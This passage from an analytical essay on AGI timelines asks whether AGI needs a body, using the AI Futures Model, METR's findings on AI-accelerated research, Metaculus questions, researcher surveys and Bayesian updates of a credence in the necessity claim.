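The argument starts from the work of AI researchers, who write code, run experiments on computers, study the results and decide what to try next. A program can do all of this from a server, and its experiments give it real feedback because they show whether a new training method beats the old one. Fjelland's objection that computers can't intervene in the world is weak here, because the experiments take place in a data centre.

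Daniel Kokotajlo, writing with colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures (2025), considers two gaps in today's methods especially plausible: AI systems don't keep learning on the job as people do, and they need far more data than people do. He doesn't list the lack of a body. He also doubts that developers must close either gap before AI can automate research, because an AI could learn from the work of all its copies and developers could retrain it often. He expects the missing advances to follow soon after research speeds up.

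The same reasoning applies to bodies. If AGI needs a body, automated researchers could work on better simulators, cheaper robots and ways to learn from less practice. Christiano gave a version of this argument in his comments on the ten-step forecast. This argument is the best reason to leave bodies out, because a forecaster can accept it without deciding how minds develop.

Kokotajlo also argues that AI has spent the past ten years overcoming one supposed limit after another. Brooks could reply that touch is different, because developers have no archive of touch data to train on. That is a fair point about robot hands, but it doesn't show that an AI researcher's job requires anything a server can't provide.

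### From coding to AGI in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, derives forecast dates from this argument. It is based on effective computation, whose growth Cotra underestimated, and has three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, AI Futures started from the time horizons of AI models, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests them. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. AI Futures extrapolated the trend, guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and converted that into a requirement for effective computation. They allowed for slower growth in chips and investment, for the help that AI gives its own developers, and for the possibility that each doubling of the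 horizon is easier than the last.

The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs people to do its research.

In the third stage AI improves itself. The milestone closest to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than the definition used here. How quickly it arrives depends partly on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *b* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

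*d* × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*) months.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With a *b* of 0.7, five doublings take about 17 months, and even an endless series would finish within 20 months. With a *b* of 1.2, five doublings take about 45 months and progress keeps slowing. AI Futures' median estimate of *b* is 1.2 if only research taste improves, but *b* is below 1 in 38 percent of its simulations. More computing power and better coding can speed up progress in either case.

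In a mid-2026 update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In AI Futures' simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considered plausible, it would take 44 months.

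All three methods gave similar dates, and AI Futures combined them in a weighted mixture. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because each is used only to estimate how much effective computation an Automated Coder needs. All three rely on the same forecast of when that much will exist. The same people also guessed the main inputs, and they acknowledge they may have been biased towards their existing views.

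The time-horizon method also depends heavily on a guess about how much easier each doubling becomes. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that guess can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year range is wider than the 12-year gap between the two medians in the worked example. A forecaster who leaves bodies out can therefore still be very uncertain about the date.

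### Where a body would enter

A body could matter in the first two stages only if good programming or research judgement depended on having one. If so, progress on those skills would level off, and this would eventually appear in the trends in coding uplift and time horizons. AI Futures therefore doesn't have to account for bodies separately here, although trends reflect only the obstacles that AI has already met.

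The inference from ability in AI research to ability in everything else is less secure. AI Futures calls its conversion of research ability into general ability very rough. An AI could be the world's best machine-learning researcher and still make a poor plan for lifting a girder. A forecaster who thinks that physical intuition requires a body should add the extra time between the automation of research and AGI.

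The model also leaves out hardware research and production. Lifland and Halstead both correct for this by shortening the last stages, since AI that designed and manufactured chips would increase the supply of computing power. For each simulation, Halstead randomly picks a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit, on the time from an Automated Coder to expert-level AI. Three quarters of his simulations therefore rule out a wait of more than ten years, whatever the cause. Someone who thought AGI might need robots would have a reason to lengthen the last stages in some simulations instead.

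Both the omission and the correction make sense if automated researchers can solve robotics quickly. But the model doesn't test that assumption, so its early dates aren't evidence that a body is unnecessary. AI Futures also assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a real-world forecast would need to allow separately for regulation or a deliberate pause.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

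The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

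METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI help alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

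The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for the next few years.

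If AI progress doubled in speed and stayed at that rate, AGI would arrive sooner, but it would arrive much sooner if the acceleration fed on itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR, where Cotra now works, measured how fast progress had become, though she took no part in the assessment. That figure alone doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating.

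Two weeks later METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a time-horizon report on publicly available models. METR had originally found that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new report adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

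Kokotajlo had been unsure whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, or about 10.2 doublings, which would take about 41 months at four months per doubling. Because growth is exponential, even a huge disagreement about the required horizon changes the forecast date by only a few years.

Models did worse when tasks called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures at desk work bear directly on research taste, which the second stage of the AI Futures Model requires, but they don't show that a body would have helped.

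### Erdil's case that thinking is not enough

The best argument against an early date depends largely on the possibility that researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, in which case faster coding will help only a little. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and about a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten. Remote work is close to cognitive work as defined here, so Erdil reached a late date without assuming that AGI needs a body.

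Erdil argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments and data from the real world, as well as thought. A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips would soon be limited by how many experiments it could run. Many of the most important software advances seem to work only at large scale, so researchers can't find them through small trials. And a researcher's job is full of messy details that coding tests leave out, so Erdil didn't expect AI to automate it much earlier than other remote work.

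Erdil gave about a 10 percent chance to a software-only acceleration within a decade. He defined this as algorithmic progress becoming ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic is far below that, so it doesn't refute him, but it does count against the idea that AI can't speed up research much until it has automated most of the economy. Erdil said his arguments on this point were not very strong.

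His 20-year figure came from two rough calculations. In the first, he estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent pace, but Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. In the second, he expected AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaced. If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, all human brains together perform roughly 10²⁵. In 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres could provide about ten times that.

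The slowdown hadn't reached every AI company by mid-2026, when AI Futures noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. AI Futures also expected that growth to slow, to between five- and sevenfold a year. Christiano's objection to Sanders's brain estimate applies to Erdil's too. Erdil answered that computers' advantage over the brain shrinks as AI takes on the work that people do best. He estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at long research tasks on the web.

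Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that Erdil's forecast has moved earlier since 2023 and Kokotajlo's has moved later. Their medians are still about 15 years apart, with Erdil's at 2045 and Kokotajlo's at 2030, although Kokotajlo's is for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Ord describes another possible delay in an interview with Wiblin (2026). He compares a superintelligence that has trained only in a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who may be the best applicant for every entry-level job but isn't ready to run Apple. He thinks the system might need between six months and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Copies could pool their experience, but however many there were, they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

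Since AGI as defined here includes senior jobs, this wait would delay it. But a chief executive's experience consists mostly of meetings, messages and the results of decisions, all of which an AI could get through a computer. Both Erdil and Ord therefore give reasons to widen the forecast for the case where AGI doesn't need a body, and a forecaster shouldn't count those reasons again for the case where it does.

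The claim that AGI needs a body can also matter less to the forecast if AGI is expected to take longer even without one. If Erdil's median of 2045 is right, engineers have 18 years to improve robots before the other obstacles are overcome, and a suitable body might be ready by then.

### Two ways to leave the body out

A forecaster can leave bodies out by setting *p* near zero, which makes the mixture almost the same as the not-needed case. A forecaster can also accept a substantial *p* but assume a short conditional delay, expecting automated researchers to develop a body quickly. The table compares these positions using the waits from the worked example, counted from January 2027. The two-year delay is invented, like the other inputs.

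| | AGI by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | 34% | 66% | 92% | 6.0 years | 21.6 years |
| *p* = 2%, median wait of 18 years if AGI needs a body | 34% | 65% | 91% | 6.1 | 22.4 |
| *p* = 50%, a body adds exactly 2 years | 24% | 61% | 91% | 7.1 | 22.7 |
| *p* = 30%, median wait of 18 years if AGI needs a body | 26% | 53% | 83% | 8.2 | 35.7 |

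The first three forecasts give almost the same chance of AGI by 2050, but the forecaster with a 50 percent credence and a two-year delay gives a lower chance by 2030 than the original mixture does. Someone who says that robots will follow "soon afterwards" can therefore ignore bodies when planning for 2050 but not when planning for 2030, because even a short delay matters for dates only a few years away.

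Setting *p* near zero is a claim about what minds require. It would be wrong if AI became excellent at research but stayed poor at other cognitive work until it had learned with a body. Faster research makes the resulting forecast error larger. Suppose AI halves the median wait to three years if AGI doesn't need a body, but does not shorten the wait if AGI does need one. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then 61 percent with a *p* of zero and 45 percent with a *p* of 30 percent. The difference is 16 points, compared with 8 in the original example.

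A forecaster with the right *p* could still be wrong to expect a short delay, because that expectation is a claim about engineering. Automated researchers might design a good robot quickly but still have to wait for factories to build it and for the robot to practise. And if AI can't do research well without a body, there will be no automated researchers to shorten the delay until somebody has already solved that problem.

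The forecaster can handle this by splitting the needed case. Let *q* be the probability that AI can automate AI research without a body, even though AGI needs one. If *q* is the chance of a short delay and 1 − *q* the chance of a long one, the formula becomes

P(AGI by *t*) = (1 − *p*) × P(AGI by *t* | not needed) + *p* × *q* × P(AGI by *t* | needed, short delay) + *p* × (1 − *q*) × P(AGI by *t* | needed, long delay)

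With a *p* of 30 percent and a *q* of 80 percent, the long delay has a weight of 6 percent. With two years for the short delay and the example's 18-year median wait for the long one, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 28 percent and the median wait is 6.9 years. The chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2050 falls from 17 to 10 percent.

So a forecaster who gives weight to the necessity claim can still reach nearly the same forecast as one who ignores it, if *q* is high and the short delay really is short. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence for a high *q*, because AI without a body already seems to account for most of a large speed-up in research. The weak results on judgement are a reason not to set *q* at 100 percent. Neither finding shows how long the automated researchers would need to produce a body and train an AI with it.

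## Does the forecast target include physical work?

Two people who agree about how minds develop and how fast robots are improving can still give very different dates for AGI if only one of them requires it to do physical work such as plumbing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require this, but AI Futures doesn't. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether AGI needs a body is therefore disagreement about what counts as AGI.

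### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when somebody will build, test and announce a general AI. Anthony (2020) wrote the first, which is about "weakly general AI" and has no robot task. The second, about "general AI", opened seven months later and includes a robot task. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, copies the second question and its criteria. Each question requires a single system to meet all four of its criteria.

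| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot award | Reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it |
| Language and knowledge | Scores 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Scores at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
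| Mathematics or programming | Matches the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or robot task | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, when connected to suitable robot hardware |

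In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts:

| | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 | About 1,800 |
| General AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 | About 1,900 |
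| Gap | 1.5 years | 3.2 years | 6.9 years | |

The earliest of these dates had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers, and others may have thought that a system already qualified but that nobody had run the tests.

The Metaculus median of 2033 that 80,000 Hours reported in February 2026 was for the second question, so it already included time for the robot task.

### Why the gap is not the delay from needing a body

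The robot task is only one of the differences between the questions, so the three-year gap between the medians is not a reliable estimate of the time that a body adds. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the Turing test is the hardest part of the weaker question because it is the only part with an opponent, and the other question has a longer and tougher Turing test.

A third question gives a rough idea of how much that matters. In August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was March 2029. A month earlier, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027. A harder conversation test may therefore add nearly two years to a forecast even when no robotics is required, although only 174 people had answered the Turing test question.

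The gap between the forecasts for weakly general AI and general AI is also unstable. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of April 2030. By late October it was June 2033, about six years after the July median for weakly general AI. A year later, the gap was half as long.

Better news about robots may explain part of the change. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, their forecast had risen to 74 percent (Metaculus, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). But a cheap robot that can learn to load a dishwasher may still be unable to fit together the small parts of a model car, which takes the kind of dexterity Brooks expects to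 be difficult.

Even if the questions differed only in the robot task and the same people answered both, the difference between the medians wouldn't be the median delay. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2027 | 2036 | 9 years |
| Second future | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Third future | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Median | 2028 | 2031 | 1 year |

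The median dates are three years apart, but the median gap is one year. Subtracting the average dates does give the average gap, which is 3.7 years.

Metaculus asks about one such gap directly, and its forecasters' median estimate is 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for an AI that can assemble a model car. Some forecasters may expect superintelligence to come first. But only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, and adding medians is no more reliable than subtracting them.

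The gap between the two dates measures how long robot skill takes to arrive after a system meets the weaker criteria, so even a perfect measurement of it would be a poor guide to whether a mind needs a body to develop. Suppose a mind does need one, and no system can pass even the weaker Turing test without it. Engineers would then have to build good robots before any system could meet either set of criteria. Both dates would be late, but the gap could be very short because the robots would already exist.

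### Every task or every occupation

A much larger gap appears in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave the dates 2047 and 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It received 1,714 answers about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 about when machines could do the same for every occupation. The answers date from autumn 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, so they are not a current forecast.

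Taken literally, both questions include physical work. Wiring a house is a task and also part of an electrician's occupation. A machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs, yet the median forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. One of their suggestions is that respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

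Some respondents may also have forecast when companies would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Other answers in the survey suggest that physical work isn't the main reason for the gap. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56. If physical work explained the gap, we would expect more of them to name plumbers and electricians. Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new home in 17 years, and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19.

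The wording of a question can move these dates a long way, even when the target stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For the question about tasks, the 50 percent point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second.

Adamczewski reports the survey answers before any curve-fitting. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that machines could do every task within 20 years and a 2 percent chance that they could do every occupation, so curve-fitting did not create the gap. He treats the two questions as versions of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.

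Pooling makes sense if wording explains most of the gap, as it probably does. But if many respondents didn't count physical work as "tasks", the pooled curve combines forecasts of two different events. To find out, researchers would have to ask questions that differ only in whether they include physical work.

Readers of later papers often see only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

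### A late date without any robots

A newer survey explicitly excludes physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

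The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the 80 percent chance that it does agree by the 50 percent conditional chance that it does so by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40 percent by that year. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, in about 2057 if we interpolate linearly between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

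| Forecast | Does the target include physical work? | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, October 2026 | No | 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI, October 2026 | Yes, one robot task | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, every task, 2023 | Yes, as worded | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation, 2023 | Yes | 2116 |

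The institute's experts expect AGI 20 years later than Metaculus forecasters do, even though the institute's definition requires no physical work and the Metaculus one requires a system that can assemble a model car. Who is forecasting and how much desk work the system must do matter more here than the robot task. The institute's definition covers every non-physical profession, while a system could meet the Metaculus criteria and still be a poor lawyer.

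The experts may also be underestimating how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round of the same panel, found that they had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

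Some forecasts combine physical and cognitive work in one scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that 69 economists gave an average probability of 14 percent to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. That scenario includes robots that can operate in any home and run factories. An economist who expected AI to master desk work by 2030, but thought such robots would take longer, would have had to give the scenario a low probability, so the 14 percent is not an estimate for cognitive AGI.

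### Required by definition or required in fact

None of these forecasts records whether people think a mind needs a body, though a few other surveys include that question. Before using a published date, a forecaster should check whether the forecast's target includes physical work.

If the forecast target includes physical work, robot ability is required by definition, and *p* is 1. Good robots might still arrive before the other abilities do, so a *p* of 1 doesn't imply a long delay. The system also doesn't have to learn with a body. An AI that learned only from text and video would pass the Metaculus test if it could assemble the Ferrari the first time somebody connected it to a robot.

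If the target covers only cognitive work, the necessity claim is an empirical hypothesis about how developers can build minds. It could be false, so forecasters should give it a credence below 1 and use the mixture formula.

Confusing the two targets can badly distort an estimate of what somebody believes. Suppose a forecaster is certain that minds don't need bodies and accepts the worked example's 66 percent chance of cognitive AGI by 2035. She also thinks that if cognitive AGI arrives by then, there is a 60 percent chance that robots will be good enough for physical work. Her chance of an AGI that does both cognitive and physical work by 2035 is then 0.6 × 66 percent, or about 40 percent.

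A reader who mistook that 40 percent for a forecast of cognitive AGI might infer that the forecaster's *p* is about 62 percent, when the forecaster's credence in the necessity claim is actually zero. In the example, the chance by 2035 is 66 percent if AGI doesn't need a body and 24 percent if it does, and weighting these by a *p* of about 62 percent gives 40 percent.

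## How much credence does the necessity claim deserve?

A forecaster who needs a value for *p* can start with the few surveys that have asked AI researchers about bodies.

### What researchers answered

The earliest survey took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build AGI, and had 21 respondents. One question was whether the first AGIs would have a physical body, a virtual one or only a minimal one (AI Impacts, *AGI-09 Survey*). *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that a few respondents were very optimistic about robotics as the path to AGI, while the rest thought robotics was probably not necessary.

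"Probably not necessary" suggests a *p* below 50 percent but well above zero. The phrase refers to robotics, so some of these people may still have thought that AGI needs a virtual body. AI Impacts warns that people at such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about when AGI will arrive. People convinced that AGI must wait for good robots may also be underrepresented, because they might have gone to a robotics conference instead.

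*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a larger poll from 2012 and 2013, with 170 responses from four groups of experts. Respondents could pick several of 17 answers to the question of which research approaches might contribute the most to AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 percent, and embodied systems got 34.9 percent, almost the same as large datasets. Only 4.1 percent chose robotics, so most of those who chose embodied systems apparently had something other than ordinary robotics in mind.

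Müller and Bostrom opened their survey with this question partly to find out whether people who thought embodied systems crucial would expect AI later than others did. They found no relevant correlation. One group of respondents came from a 2011 philosophy conference where Dreyfus, whose argument Fjelland revived, gave a keynote. Even this group's choices of approach didn't differ significantly from the other groups', except on whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software).

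The most recent of these surveys accompanied a report on the future of AI research by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers. Of those who answered its questions on embodiment, 75 percent agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. On whether research on embodied AI requires robots or can use simulated worlds, 52 percent called robotics useful and 20 percent called it essential. According to Robohub's *Report on the future of AI research*, 475 researchers took part in the survey, but only 31 percent, or about 147, answered the questions on embodiment. Three quarters of those said that embodied AI was at least somewhat relevant to their own work, so they were not a neutral sample.

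The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a better-known result from the same survey, that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't necessarily support the necessity claim, because a researcher might think that AGI needs better memory, or explicit rules and logic, which an AI could have without a body.

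Opinion also varies by country. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, finds that many scientists and large companies in the United States and Europe regard language models and their extensions as the most promising path to AGI. Interest in embodiment, both physical and virtual, is greater in China. *China's Embodied AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how leading Chinese scientists approach embodiment as a remedy for the limits of large models. A survey with mainly Western respondents could therefore understate support for embodiment. However, scientists can see embodiment as a remedy for those limits without believing that AGI requires it.

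### Will have a body, would benefit from one, or needs one

None of these surveys measured *p*, because "the first AGI will have a body", "a body would help" and "AGI needs a body" are different claims.

The AGI-09 question was about what the first AGI will have. If AGI needs a body, the first one will have a body, but it might also have one because robots turned out to be the quickest route, as Ma and Narayanan expect. Assuming that AGI arrives,

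P(first AGI has a body) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × P(first AGI has a body | not needed)

Suppose an expert gives a 50 percent chance that the first AGI will have a body. If the expert also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that developers would give it a body even if it didn't need one, then *p*, the probability that AGI needs a body, is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.7, or 29 percent. If that chance is 10 percent, *p* is 44 percent, and if it is 50 percent, *p* is zero. The expert's probability that the first AGI will have a body is therefore only an upper limit on *p*.

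Müller and Bostrom asked what would help, and the answers don't even limit how many respondents could think a body is necessary. Someone who thinks a body would contribute a great deal may also think AI could be built without one. Something can also be necessary without being among the largest contributions. AI needs electricity, for example, but few researchers would name power stations as the approach most likely to produce it. Many recent claims about bodies are also about what would help. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, describes a team of neuroscientists who think a sense of embodiment would make AI safer and better at reasoning. Despite the article's title, better reasoning is a reason to think a body would help, which doesn't show that AI needs one. Fellous and colleagues do hypothesise that a body is necessary.

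The share of experts who choose an answer is also different from the probability that the answer is right. If every expert gave the necessity claim a 30 percent chance, none would say yes when asked whether AGI needs a body. If 30 percent were certain that it does and the rest were certain that it doesn't, 30 percent would say yes. The average credence is 30 percent in both cases.

Two works that directly discuss necessity give reasons to keep *p* below one half. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, there is good evidence that human concepts depend on sensing and moving, but the claim that a system without a body can't reach general intelligence goes beyond the evidence. Even the AAAI chapter on embodied AI, which presents the case for bodies, describes a body as sufficient but "not strictly necessary" for learning about causes. A starting credence of 30 percent is compatible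 with all of this, but so are 15 and 45 percent.

### Changing *p* when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. Suppose the planner in the bridge example learns that, within a month, the permit authority writes to 75 percent of towns that need a permit and to none that don't. A month passes without a letter. Out of 100 such towns, 30 need a permit, and 7.5 of those get no letter, nor do the 70 that don't need one. So 7.5 of the 77.5 towns without a letter need a permit, and the planner's credence should fall from 30 percent to 9.7 percent.

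What matters is how likely the observation is in each case. Here silence has a probability of 100 percent if the town needs no permit and 25 percent if it does, so it is four times as likely in the first case. This number is the likelihood ratio. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are *p* divided by 1 − *p*:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | needed) / P(observation | not needed)

A 30 percent credence that AGI needs a body is equivalent to odds of 3 to 7. Evidence that is four times as likely if AGI doesn't need a body would change those odds to 3 to 28, which is a credence of 3/31, or 9.7 percent. In the worked example, this would lower the median wait from 8.2 to 6.6 years.

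| Likelihood of the observation if AGI doesn't need a body, compared with if it does | New *p* | AGI by 2030 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as likely | 63% | 17% | 12.2 years | 51.0 years |
| Equally likely | 30% | 26% | 8.2 | 35.7 |
| 1.5 times as likely | 22% | 28% | 7.5 | 31.9 |
| 4 times as likely | 10% | 32% | 6.6 | 25.8 |
| 10 times as likely | 4% | 33% | 6.2 | 23.3 |

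Evidence against the claim has less and less effect on the dates, because the forecast can't become earlier than the not-needed case. Evidence for the claim can move them much further. An observation that is four times as likely if AGI needs a body adds 4 years to the median, while one of equal strength on the other side takes off only 1.6. (Merely waiting without seeing AGI also raises *p* a little, because a long wait is more likely if AGI needs a body.)

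The table keeps the forecasts for the two cases fixed, but an impressive result from an AI might change them as well as *p*. Suppose it leads the forecaster to lower the median wait in the not-needed case from 6 years to 4, while *p* stays at 30 percent. The chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 26 to 37 percent, a larger change than even the strongest evidence in the table produces. A forecaster who becomes more optimistic after such a result should therefore work out whether it is evidence about what minds need, about how fast AI is improving, or about both.

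### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. In September OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to that problem.

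Claude has no body, so this proof is evidence against the claim that AGI needs one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such a proof was if AGI needs a body and how likely it was if AGI doesn't. For example, a forecaster might judge in hindsight that the chance of one by the end of 2026 was 40 percent if AGI doesn't need a body and 10 percent if it does. The likelihood ratio is then four, and *p*, the probability that AGI needs a body, falls from 30 to about 10 percent.

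A defender of the necessity claim can reply that mathematics is where a body matters least. Mathematicians publish their results as text, a computer can check a proof, and the work requires no physical labour. In 1948 Turing listed mathematics among the subjects for a brain without a body, and Fjelland already regarded Go as part of an idealised world in which computers could do well, so defenders didn't invent this reply after the event. On this view, a machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis and still judge poorly how a crew should lift a girder.

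The reply lowers the likelihood ratio by raising the probability of the proof if AGI does need a body. The forecaster's 30 percent might consist of a 10 percent chance that AGI needs a body even for advanced mathematics and a 20 percent chance that it needs one only for other kinds of cognitive work.

| | Before the proof | Chance of such a proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a body, even for mathematics | 10% | 4% | 1% |
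| AGI needs a body, but not for mathematics | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| AGI doesn't need a body | 70% | 40% | 77% |

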